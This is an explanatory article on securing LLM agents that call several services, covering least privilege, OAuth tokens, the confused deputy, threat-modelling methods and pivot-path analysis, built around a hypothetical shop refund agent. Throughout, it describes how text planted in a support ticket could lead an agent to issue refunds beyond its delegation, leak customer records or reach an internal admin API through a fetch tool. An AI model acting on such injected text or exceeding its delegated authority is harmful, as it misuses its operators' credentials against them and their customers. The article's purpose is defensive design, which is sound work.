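# Least-privilege credentials and trust boundaries in LLM agent systems that call several services

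## What an LLM agent is and how it gets permission to act

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and carries them out through other software. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also read a mailbox, update a customer record or send money. For each of these it needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. An agent that works across several services holds or borrows several credentials at once while reading text from customers, web pages and emails. To limit what that text can make the agent do, engineers mainly use two methods that are decades older than language models. They issue least-privilege credentials, which permit only what the current job needs, and they place checks at trust boundaries, the points where data or a request passes between parties that should not automatically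 trust each other.

A support worker at an online shop might ask an agent to answer customer ticket 4711 and refund the customer up to £50. The ticket is in a helpdesk system, and refunds go through a payment service. Each has an API (application programming interface), the set of requests it accepts from other programs.

### One tool call from start to finish

The language model in this agent cannot reach either service. It takes in text and produces text. A separate program, the orchestrator, runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out the tool calls it proposes. A tool is an operation with a name, a description and a list of the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop. With the credentials filled in, it runs like this for ticket 4711:

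1. The orchestrator sends the model the support worker's request along with descriptions of the available tools: say, one that reads a ticket, one that posts a reply and one that issues a refund.
2. The model answers with a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments: read ticket, number 4711. Nothing has happened at the helpdesk yet.
3. The orchestrator extracts the arguments, attaches the credential for the helpdesk API and sends an ordinary web request.
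4. The helpdesk API checks the credential and returns the ticket, including whatever the customer wrote in it.
5. The orchestrator sends the model the whole conversation so far, now with the ticket text at the end. The model proposes the next call, perhaps a refund of £30, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

Step 2 produces only a proposal. The code that acts on it in step 3 is ordinary software, which its developer can program to refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, concludes from this that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the permission decision, never as the decision itself. The trouble starts in step 5, because the customer's text and the support worker's instructions are now in the same context, the text from which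 the model produces its next output.

Some tools run outside the orchestrator. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, where a single request can trigger several searches before the developer's program receives anything. These calls do not normally pass through the orchestrator before they run, so a developer cannot rely on a check there to stop them.

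### Who asks, who chooses, who holds the credential, who executes

Without an agent, the support worker would log in to the payment service with her own account, choose the refund amount and submit the request herself. The payment service would only have to check whether she may issue refunds.

With the agent, different parties do these jobs. The support worker makes a request, and the model chooses the action and fills in the amount. The orchestrator holds the credential, which the shop may have set up months earlier for all its support staff, and the payment service carries out the action. Surapani and colleagues trace most of the difficulty to this separation, because the service receives a valid credential that does not by itself show whether the worker wanted this refund, the model misread the ticket, or the customer manipulated the model into requesting it.

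Real systems often add more parties. The orchestrator may hand part of the task to a sub-agent, which has its own model and perhaps its own credentials. A tool server, which offers tools to agents and usually calls another API to carry them out, may stand between the orchestrator and the payment service. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to agents. Security engineers use the term principal for any person, organisation or program whose authority counts in deciding whether an action is allowed. The survey arranges principals in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the services that the tools reach. The agent needs permission to use the helpdesk, which is in the last layer and also supplies text that strangers wrote.

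### Authentication, authorization and tokens

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. An orchestrator can authenticate with a genuine credential over an encrypted connection and then request a £500 refund on a ticket for which the worker allowed £50. A service that checks only the credential will pay the refund, even though the orchestrator lacks authority for that request.

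The simplest credential in common use is the API key, a long string that a service issues to a customer's program and that the program sends with each request. A key usually covers a whole account or endpoint and tends to stay valid until someone revokes it. It is also a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it gets the same access as its owner. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to the main specification of the same name, defines a bearer token as one that gives access to any party in possession of it, without requiring the party to prove control of a cryptographic key.

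OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the older practice of giving the program one's password. The program had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program using it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a specific set of permissions and a lifetime.

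| Role | What it does | In the case of ticket 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Can grant access to the protected resource | The support worker, within the rights the shop gave her |
| Client | Makes requests on the owner's behalf | The orchestrator |
| Authorization server | Authenticates the owner, obtains her approval and issues tokens | The shop's sign-in service |
| Resource server | Hosts the resource and accepts tokens | The payment API |

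The orchestrator first asks for the worker's authorization, preferably by sending her to the authorization server. She signs in and approves there, so her password never reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator receives a grant, a credential that represents her approval. It then authenticates itself and exchanges the grant for an access token. It presents the token to the payment API, which validates it and serves the request.

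OAuth also lets a program obtain a token with its own credentials, without any worker taking part. Hardt calls this the client credentials grant, and a program typically uses it when acting on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement. If the shop connects its agent this way, the payment API receives a token that carries the agent's authority, but the grant doesn't show which employee asked for a refund or whether she could have issued it herself.

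A token's scope is the set of operations it permits. In OAuth, scope is a list of short strings that the authorization server defines, and the server may grant less than the client requested. A token's audience is the service it was issued for, and only that service should accept it. One authorization server may issue tokens for several services, so if the payment API does not check the audience, it may accept a token meant for the helpdesk.

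Ordinary scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope that permits sending email but does not specify the recipient or the task. Similarly, a token with a scope for issuing refunds does not include the number 4711 or the £50 limit, which the worker stated only in a sentence to the agent.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standard for judging such arrangements comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. Two of them apply directly to agents.

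Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens an investigation because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. For ticket 4711, the agent needs permission to read that ticket, post one reply, and refund one order by up to £50. A credential that lets it read every ticket and refund every order violates the principle even if the agent never misuses it.

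Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Suppose the shop withdraws the worker's right to issue refunds at noon, while the agent still holds a token from nine o'clock. If the payment API looks only at whether the token has expired, it is relying on a remembered result. (Where to put the check for each call is a large subject in its own right, and it comes up again later.)

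Saltzer and Schroeder offer both principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, which the designer should then either account for or show to be unimportant. Agents easily violate least privilege because they are useful for their flexibility. A developer who cannot predict which tools a request will need is strongly tempted to supply all of them at the start.

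### Hardy's compiler

A program with too much authority can do harm even if its code has no faults and nobody steals its credentials. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

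Hardy then explains why each obvious repair fails. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse file names in its own directory, but some users had legitimate access to files there, and the directory's name had not existed when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that would leave the other sensitive files exposed and require a new version of the compiler whenever somebody added one. The output code had been correct until the staff granted the licence.

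He attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It needed the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it could not indicate which it was using. A program in this position is a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks authority can induce it to use its own authority.

The engineers added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. With it, the request for the billing file would have failed, as it should have. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had kinds of authority other than file access.

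The underlying condition is called ambient authority, which means that a program's permissions apply to whatever it requests, without the request specifying which permission it relies on. The compiler supplied a file name, and the operating system looked for any permission that would allow the request.

Hardy favours capabilities instead. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to a particular object. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Each ticket both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler. Hardy was an architect at Key Logic, which developed a capability-based operating system, so his report that such systems turned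 out smaller and performed very well deserves some caution, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on that report.

Many agents have the same problem as Hardy's compiler. When the model proposes a refund, the orchestrator attaches the payment token because the call goes to the payment API, regardless of whose words led to the proposal. A bearer token resembles a capability in that anyone who holds it can use it, but a token for all refunds isn't tied to a particular refund. Some newer formats let a holder restrict what a token permits before passing it on, which brings it closer to the capabilities Hardy described.

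### Prompt injection, and how an agent differs from a compiler

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs, where one candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it. The article contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training or formatting that marks some of the text as data lowers the risk but doesn't create a boundary. David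 C therefore thinks it quite possible that programmers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

An agent can therefore become a confused deputy. The customer who wrote ticket 4711 has no account at the payment service and no right to issue refunds, but the orchestrator has a credential that can issue them. If a passage in the ticket leads the model to propose a refund to some other account, and nothing outside the model stops the call, the customer has used the shop's authority. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that place text where an application will later retrieve it. The paper demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat feature, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, and showed that retrieved text could determine whether and how an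 application called other APIs. The models tested are long out of date, so the results show how the attacks work but not how often they succeed today.

Surapani and colleagues identify three ways this situation differs from a confused deputy inside one operating system, and each makes the agent harder to secure.

- **The decision is probabilistic.** Given the same file name, the compiler did the same thing every time, and an engineer could trace why. A model's choice depends on everything in its context and can vary between runs. An agent that ignores a hostile ticket in a hundred tests may still act on a reworded one.
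- **Authority is spread over several parties.** Hardy's compiler had two masters on one machine, and a single operating system could see both. The authority behind a refund may come from the worker, the shop, the orchestrator and a sub-agent, while the payment service that has to decide may see only the last credential in the chain.
- **The hostile request arrives as content.** Tymshare's user entered a file name in a field meant for file names, so at least everyone knew which input to examine. The request in ticket 4711 is a sentence in a complaint, and the agent cannot do its job without reading the complaint.

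These differences affect how well Hardy's remedy works for LLM agents. The survey holds that strict use of capabilities prevents the confused deputy problem by design, though it found no agent framework that enforces them from end to end. That seems right for authority the agent does not hold. If its capability covers only one refund of up to £50 on one order, no wording in the complaint can produce a refund of £500. But the complaint can still influence whether the agent uses that capability. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do once confused. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the agent from issuing any refund after reading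 ticket 4711, since the customer could not issue one. The support worker, or a check that does not depend on the model's reading of the complaint, would have to approve the payment.

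## Modelling the trust boundaries between orchestrator, external APIs and internal services

To apply such a rule, the shop has to know whose text reaches the model and which services the model's output can reach. Engineers work this out by threat modelling, which means drawing the system and looking for places where an attacker could misuse it. A network diagram is not enough for an agent, because even though the customer who wrote ticket 4711 cannot connect to any of the shop's internal services, the words in the ticket may lead the agent to call them.

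### The shop's system in full

The support worker gives her request to the orchestrator. The orchestrator reads and answers tickets at the helpdesk, a ticketing service that another company runs, and looks up customers in the shop's internal customer-records service. It can also open web pages with a web-fetch tool, for example to check where a parcel is. It passes refunds to a refund sub-agent, which calls the shop's internal billing service, and billing instructs the payment service.

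The company network also has an admin API, which technicians use to look up account details. Nobody intended the agent to use this API, but it requires no credential and accepts requests from any caller on the network. The web-fetch tool runs on that network, so the agent can reach the API through it.

### The modelling procedure

1. **List the components and their owners.** Ownership shows who can change a component without asking the shop. The helpdesk company, for instance, decides what its API returns and what it does with the data it receives. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, call the boundary between agent and tool semi-trusted for this reason: the agent's operator chooses the tool, but someone else runs it under their own data policy.

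2. **List the credentials each component holds, and what each one permits.** The list should include anything that works like a credential. The web-fetch tool has no key or token, but its place on the network is all the admin API asks for.

3. **Draw who may call whom.** An arrow belongs wherever one component can cause a request to another, whether or not anybody planned it. The web-fetch tool takes its address from the model, so it has an arrow to everything its machine can reach. Billing and customer records are on the same network, but they only send requests to fixed addresses, so they get no arrow to the admin API. Indirect effects count too. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, describes an agent that may not send external email but calls a tool that triggers another program, which sends it.

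4. **Mark who can write the text each component reads.** Here the owner of the service is a poor guide. Customer records is an internal service, but customers fill in their own names, addresses and order notes. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, reports a staged scenario in which an order comment carried instructions to a customer-service agent.

5. **Mark every crossing that needs a check.** *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, records three things for each boundary: the data that crosses it, the privileged operation further on, and the component that handles the transition. The last of these is where a developer could put the check.

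For the shop, the first, second and fourth steps give this table.

| Component | Owner | Access it holds | Who can write what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Shop | Helpdesk token for all tickets, customer-records token for all customers | The worker, and anyone whose text its tools return |
| Refund sub-agent | Shop | Billing token for all refunds | The orchestrator, and so indirectly the same people |
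| Helpdesk | Outside company | Its own store of tickets | Anyone who can email the shop |
| Web-fetch tool | Shop | A place on the company network | Anyone who publishes a web page |
| Customer records | Shop | The customer database | Staff and customers |
| Billing | Shop | A key for the payment service | The sub-agent, which supplies order and amount |
| Admin API | Shop | All account details | Any caller on the company network |

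The third and fifth steps identify the trust boundary crossings. Each check in the last column runs in ordinary software, outside any model.

| Crossing | What crosses | What an unchecked call could do | Where a check could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to customer records | A customer number | Read any customer's record | Customer records |
| Orchestrator to helpdesk | A ticket number and a reply | Send private data to whoever wrote the ticket | Orchestrator |
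| Web-fetch tool to any address | An address the model chose | Look up accounts at the admin API | Web-fetch tool or network |
| Sub-agent to billing | An order number and an amount | Refund any order | Billing |

The tables go out of date easily. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's range of possible actions grows when somebody adds a tool or when a tool server changes its descriptions, even if the organisation deploys no new code. They also warn of "shadow agents", which staff set up without registering, so they appear in no inventory. They recommend recording which tools each agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and which principal is accountable for it.

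### Two graphs, one for authority and one for information

An arrow from the orchestrator to the helpdesk shows only that the orchestrator may call the helpdesk, not who gave it that right or that a stranger's text comes back with the answer. Surapani and colleagues therefore use two directed graphs. The principal and delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The information and provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow.

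In the shop, the worker and the shop delegate authority to refund to the orchestrator, which delegates it to the sub-agent. The customer has no part in this delegation, but information from the customer flows through the helpdesk to the orchestrator, then to the sub-agent and into the arguments of a refund. A developer who looked only at the delegation graph would see a chain of legitimate parties and miss the customer's influence on the refund. The information graph alone would show that influence, but not whether the worker had asked for a refund.

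The helpdesk appears in both graphs because it receives requests, for which the agent needs authority to read a ticket or post a reply, and is also a source of untrusted text. Surapani and colleagues trace the prompt injection problem to this double role of the tool endpoint. An authenticated, authorized call to the helpdesk can return text written by someone with no authority. Each call therefore needs two arrows in the information graph, one for the outgoing arguments and one for the returned result. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a defence that builds its graph this way while the agents run. In its example, a text message asks to remove an app, and the agent that reads messages forwards the request to a second agent that controls the phone's settings. The defence blocks the second agent's call, so the graph never gains a return arrow from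 the tool.

The delegation graph contains the survey's five layers of principals, numbered 0 to 4: user, deploying organisation, orchestrator, sub-agents and services. The user's authority should limit every layer below. The deploying organisation, here the shop, can forbid something the worker asks for, and it may connect tools that a particular worker has no right to use.

The numbers indicate levels of authority. Delegation does not have to follow a fixed route and can branch, merge or run between equals. In a well-formed system, delegated authority only narrows as it passes down. The shop's system already breaks this rule, because the worker allowed one refund of up to £50 but the sub-agent holds a token for all refunds.

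Surapani and colleagues describe each tool invocation by seven parts. They offer the description as a common vocabulary, without formal semantics. For a refund on ticket 4711, the parts might be:

| Part of the invocation | Value for this refund |
|---|---|
| Ordered chain of principals | Worker, shop, orchestrator, refund sub-agent |
| Requested operation | Issue a refund |
| Target endpoint or object | The customer's order in the billing service |
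| Arguments | £30, to the card that paid |
| Delegated scope | One refund on this order, up to £50 |
| Time and session | The worker's current task |
| Provenance evidence | Limit from the worker's request, amount from the ticket |

With an ordinary token, billing receives only the operation, the target, the arguments and some proof that the sub-agent may issue refunds.

### Pivot paths, and what ticket 4711 can reach

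The two graphs together allow an exact definition of the danger. Take the information graph, with *V* as its set of points (pieces of content, components and operations) and *E* as its set of arrows. An arrow leads to an operation only if the service would accept the call, whether because of a token or because of the caller's place on the network. Now mark three sets:

- *A*, the points in *V* whose content an attacker can write
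- *P*, the operations in *V* that the shop wants to protect
- *C*, the arrows in *E* on which a check compares the proposed call with what the user delegated

A pivot path starts in *A*, ends in *P* and uses no arrow in *C*. The delegation graph supplies the standard for deciding which arrows belong in *C*. Checking that a token is genuine and unexpired doesn't put an arrow in *C*, because the check doesn't compare anything with the worker's request.

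A simple search finds these paths. It deletes the arrows in *C*, starts from the points in *A*, and follows arrows until it reaches no new points. The shop has four operations to protect: posting a reply, reading a customer record, issuing a refund and looking up an account through the admin API. At first it has no checks of the required kind, so *C* is empty. Suppose the attacker controls only the text of ticket 4711.

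| Round | Newly reached components | Newly reached protected operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | None |
| 2 | Web-fetch tool, refund sub-agent | Post a reply, read a customer record |
| 3 | None | Look up an account, issue a refund |

One complaint can reach all four operations, including one on a service that nobody connected to the agent.

Moving the web-fetch tool to a machine with no route into the company network removes the arrow from the tool to the admin API. The first two rounds are unchanged, but the third reaches only the refund, so three of the four operations remain. The worker loses nothing, since she never needed the agent to use the admin API.

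The shop can't handle refunds the same way, because deleting the arrow from the sub-agent to billing would end them. It can instead add a check there that compares the order and the amount with the worker's request. That arrow then joins *C*, and the search stops at the sub-agent. The complaint may still lead the agent to refund £50 where £20 would have been fair, since the worker's delegation allows such a refund and the definition covers only calls outside the delegation.

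Two operations are left, reading a record and posting a reply. If the agent reads another customer's record and includes the address in its reply, the writer of the ticket receives private data. Surapani and colleagues list this combination of a permitted read and a tool that transmits data as a separate threat. OWASP's threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent can chain tools to bypass controls that each API enforces correctly. To find such leaks, the shop has to run a second search, from the data it wants to keep private to the places an outsider can read. Here the search finds a path from customer records through the orchestrator to the ticket reply.

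#### Where the attacker stands

The result of the search depends on where it begins, so a threat model has to specify the attacker's position. Surapani and colleagues and Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on attacks against agents, give overlapping lists. In the shop, the positions would be:

- **An outside author** controls a ticket or a web page and depends on the agent to read it.
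- **A careless or malicious worker** gives instructions directly, so the relevant limit is her own authority.
- **A compromised sub-agent** starts one arrow away from billing and already has the token.
- **A dishonest tool provider** can write names and descriptions that the model reads when it chooses a tool.
- **A supplier of software or data** can tamper with a component before the shop installs it.
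- **A compromised service**, such as the helpdesk after a break-in, can change any ticket, including notes that the shop's own staff wrote.
- **A network attacker** intercepts or replays calls between components.
- **An insider** can grant a credential that is too broad, which adds arrows to the graph.

Li and Xu study passive observers, who read the data they receive without attacking the system. These observers include tool operators who keep and analyse the arguments of each call, observers on the network, and parties who combine data from several tools. In a test with 20 everyday tasks on three models from 2024, between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained private information that the tool did not need. The test was small and the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A trust-boundary model should still include passive observers, because data can leak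 to a tool's operator without any injected text.

#### Distance, and paths that lead nowhere

Dehghantanha proposes a "Privilege-Escalation Distance", the number of arrows on the graph's shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action, and interprets a higher value as more barriers. This number is a bad guide to how well a system is protected unless the analyst gives the arrows different weights, which Dehghantanha allows. If the refund and the account lookup are the privileged actions, the shop's original distance is three. Cutting off the admin API makes the system plainly safer but leaves the distance at three, because the refund path is equally long. If the orchestrator called billing directly, the distance would be two, so putting a sub-agent between them raises it to three even though the sub-agent checks nothing.

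A path is also only a possible attack, because the model might ignore the ticket or a filter might stop the call. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses an agent's source code and builds a graph of its components, known weaknesses and built-in defences. The tool then searches for paths from outside inputs to security-critical operations and tries each one on the running agent. Across five open-source software-engineering agents, it found an average of 14 paths per agent and triggered an average of 8.8 vulnerabilities, a ratio of about 63%. The remaining paths may be harmless, or the tool may have failed to find the right input. The ratio is still high for a graph search, which suggests that a team short of time should start with the paths.

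The arrows also need more detail than a list of dangerous operations would give. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) compares three agent tools that all contain the same command-execution operation, and argues that the risk also depends on how information reaches the operation and the security context in which it runs.

### What other threat-modelling methods capture and miss

Most engineers would start with a data-flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. Many then apply STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Such a diagram is close to the information graph, and STRIDE is good at prompting ordinary questions, such as whether the admin API can tell one caller from another. But the diagram doesn't represent delegation, so a £30 refund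 and a £500 refund appear as the same flow from the sub-agent to billing.

Agents also fit badly into the diagram's categories. The security consultancy Bishop Fox notes in *Taking Maestro in Stride* that an agent is at once a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, and that one process may treat it as a trusted insider while another should treat it as a possible attacker. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* splits tampering into two categories for a similar reason. Hostile data can enter where the program assembles the prompt or where it dispatches tools and loads skills, and different components handle those two boundaries.

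The way analysts draw zones can cause a more serious error. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries, and assumes that flows inside each boundary are secure because the components there trust each other. This assumption saves a lot of work, but if the shop drew a single boundary around its company network, the arrow from the web-fetch tool to the admin API would lie inside it, and the analyst would never examine that flow.

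Evidence on how well threat-modelling methods perform on such systems is limited. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a real business system in which language models process customers' emails and write market reports. All three methods use data-flow diagrams and claim to handle AI. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications. The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, which the other two found in every process examined. All three missed supply-chain threats and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its job needs). The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which risks. Still, excessive agency is the risk closest to least privilege, and a team that relied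 on any of these methods could have finished its analysis without asking what each credential permits.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. The category should prompt an analyst to look for injection in ticket 4711, but it doesn't show where the injected text can go.

OWASP's threat guide describes threats against a reference architecture, including the confused deputy and over-broad API scopes. It follows no particular method, on the grounds that methods can put off newcomers. OWASP (2025) has also published a top ten for agentic applications, which lists tool misuse separately from the abuse of identity and privilege. Such lists help teams check for missed threats and give them common names for problems, but they are the same for every company. The shop can learn from a list that agents inherit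 excessive permissions, but it needs a diagram of its own system to see that the web-fetch tool is on the wrong network.

The most elaborate scheme made for agents is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It sorts threats into seven layers, which IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, the agent ecosystem, and evaluation and observability. Version 2.0, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, has ten layers in three operational domains, with identity management and monitoring running across them. (These layers sort technology and threats. They are unrelated to Surapani and colleagues' layers of principals.)

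MAESTRO covers far more than reachability, including poisoned data and faults in the model. In a later article, Huang also uses it to place threats relevant here, such as a confused deputy in a handoff between agents, or a combination of tools that gives an agent more privilege than each tool alone. But one pivot path runs through several layers. The route from ticket 4711 to the admin API involves data, an agent framework and a network. An analyst going through the layers in turn could note a modest weakness in each and miss that they connect. Analysts using MAESTRO are meant to look for cross-layer threats, but they still need something like the graph to find them. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call the framework a "conceptual map" and complain that companies have agents in production without threat models for them.

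Dehghantanha comes nearest to the pivot path. The paper draws a causal threat graph, whose arrows carry the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and marks where a defence could interrupt the path. It also describes five common attack paths:

- A user's prompt leads directly to misuse of a tool.
- Instructions in retrieved content lead the model to misuse a tool.
- An attacker uses one tool to prepare the conditions for misusing another.
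- Poisoned text in a search index affects a later answer.
- One agent passes hostile instructions to others.

The refund path in the shop combines the second and the fifth, since text from a ticket travels through the orchestrator to a sub-agent. The cross-tool path is the hardest to notice because its separate steps can look harmless. The causal graph records influence, so it can show that a ticket may bring about a refund, but it doesn't record what the worker allowed, which is the other half of the comparison.

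### Can a boundary around a model hold?

One possible objection to all these diagrams is that they depend on a trust boundary that doesn't exist. David C argues that a language model does not keep instructions and data apart, and Huang calls the line between them "porous". If nobody can tell which sentence caused a tool call, an arrow passing through the model seems to mean very little.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that established program analysis tools for tracing data through code treat a language model's output as opaque and never mark it as coming from an untrusted source. The tools therefore miss every flow through the model, such as one from a ticket to a refund request. The paper tries to recover these flows by using 25 labels to classify how the parts of a prompt can influence the output.

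The reachability calculation above already uses a cruder answer for security purposes, which is to assume that anything the model reads can influence anything it outputs. Every input to the orchestrator then connects to every output, and no boundary inside the model is necessary. The boundary is at the outgoing calls, where ordinary software can compare a refund with the worker's limit without knowing which sentence led to it. Schneider's advice to treat agents as trust boundaries makes sense only in this form, and he does place enforcement at the "sinks", meaning the payments, messages and other actions at the end of the path. The objection therefore rules out any plan that relies on the model to keep instructions and data apart, but it does not rule out checking the model's output, provided that the standard for the check comes from somewhere the attacker cannot write.

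*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a defence that meets this condition using two graphs. A planning model, which sees only the user's request and the list of tools, writes an authorization graph that sets out the expected calls and, for each sensitive argument, the tools whose results may supply it. A second model reads everything the agent read and draws a graph of what the agent did. Hostile text can mislead this second model, so the check on where a value came from searches the raw tool results instead of relying on the model's account of them. In the shop, the authorization graph could require the order number in a refund to come from customer records, so a number that appeared only in the complaint would fail the check.

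In the researchers' own tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the share of successful attacks on an agent using GPT-4o fell from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attacks fell from 39% to 2%, but the agent completed only 51%. Some of that loss is expected, because the crude assumption marks almost everything an agent does as influenced by outsiders, which leads a strict system to block a lot of legitimate work. Wang and colleagues report that an agent using a rival defence with stronger formal guarantees completed only about a quarter of its tasks.

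Their protection has two gaps that matter for ticket 4711. The planner is immune to injected text only as long as none reaches it, but when the next step depends on what the agent finds, the system has to extend the authorization during the run. Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks in which the hostile value comes from the source that is supposed to provide it. A customer's complaint is the proper source for what the customer says went wrong, so if the customer claims £45 of damage when there was none, the refund is below £50 and the two graphs match.

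## How API pivoting works

In API pivoting, an attacker influences an agent through one API to make it act on another service that the attacker cannot reach or has no right to use. For example, the customer who wrote ticket 4711 can influence the shop's agent through the helpdesk. If the agent then queries the admin API, or refunds an order the worker never mentioned, the customer has used the agent to reach a service they could not have used directly. A search for pivot paths finds the services that an attacker can reach through the ticket in this way. To close a path, the shop also has to know why the service at the end of it accepts the call, because the right control depends on the reason.

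### Lateral movement, confused deputies and SSRF

API pivoting has no standard definition. The nearest established term is lateral movement, which MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attack techniques and software weaknesses, defines as the techniques attackers use to enter and control remote systems on a network. The customer in the example does not enter or control any remote system. They write one ticket, and the shop's own software makes every connection after that. *Lateral Movement*, MITRE's corresponding entry for attacks on AI systems, notes that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

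Other writers have coined their own names. Schneider proposes "agent-mediated lateral movement" and argues that it is a third kind of lateral movement, alongside movement through network connections and movement with stolen credentials, because the attacker never touches the credentials. *AI-induced lateral movement*, a glossary entry from the industry site NHIMG, describes much the same thing. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) use "Cross-Tool Harvesting and Polluting" for attacks that hijack the order in which an agent uses its tools and then collect or corrupt private information. These attacks overlap with API pivoting but need not reach a second service.

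The confused deputy is a better starting point, because MITRE's *CWE-441* treats it as a weakness with a definite cause: a program forwards a request without sufficiently preserving where the request came from. The full text of the entry, in GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, sets three conditions for calling this a vulnerability:

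1. The intermediary has different privileges from the party that sends the request, or runs on a different system.
2. Something prevents the attacker from making the request to the target directly.
3. The attacker can create a request that the intermediary does not explicitly intend to forward for them. It may go to an unexpected address, or it may go to a permitted service and contain a forbidden command.

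In API pivoting, the intermediary is an agent, and the attacker's influence enters through one API and takes effect through another. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a narrower weakness in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach. MITRE's *CWE-918* classifies SSRF as a kind of confused deputy and marks it as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. SSRF includes cases where an agent fetches the wrong address, but not cases where it sends a harmful request to the right one.

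The confused-deputy entry also recommends that the intermediary pass on the identity of whoever started the transaction. In its example, an untrusted microcontroller on a chip cannot read certain protected data, but gets another component to copy the data for it. Once that component forwards the microcontroller's identity, the request fails. This remedy only partly works for ticket 4711, because the support worker started the transaction and the customer's words carry no identity that the orchestrator could forward. Passing on the worker's identity would let billing apply the worker's own limits, but a refund that the customer engineered would still appear to come from the worker.

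### The attacker's influence and the agent's authority

In every pivot, the attacker writes something that affects what the model proposes, and the agent supplies whatever makes the target accept the call, such as a credential or a place on the network.

A filter that catches nine out of ten hostile tickets does not limit the agent's payment authority when it reads the tenth, and narrowing the agent's token does not make the model harder to mislead. The shop has much more control over the agent's authority than over what influences the agent, because the agent has to read tickets.

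| Route | What the agent supplies | Why the target accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A fetch tool reaches an internal address | A place on the company network | The target trusts every caller on that network |
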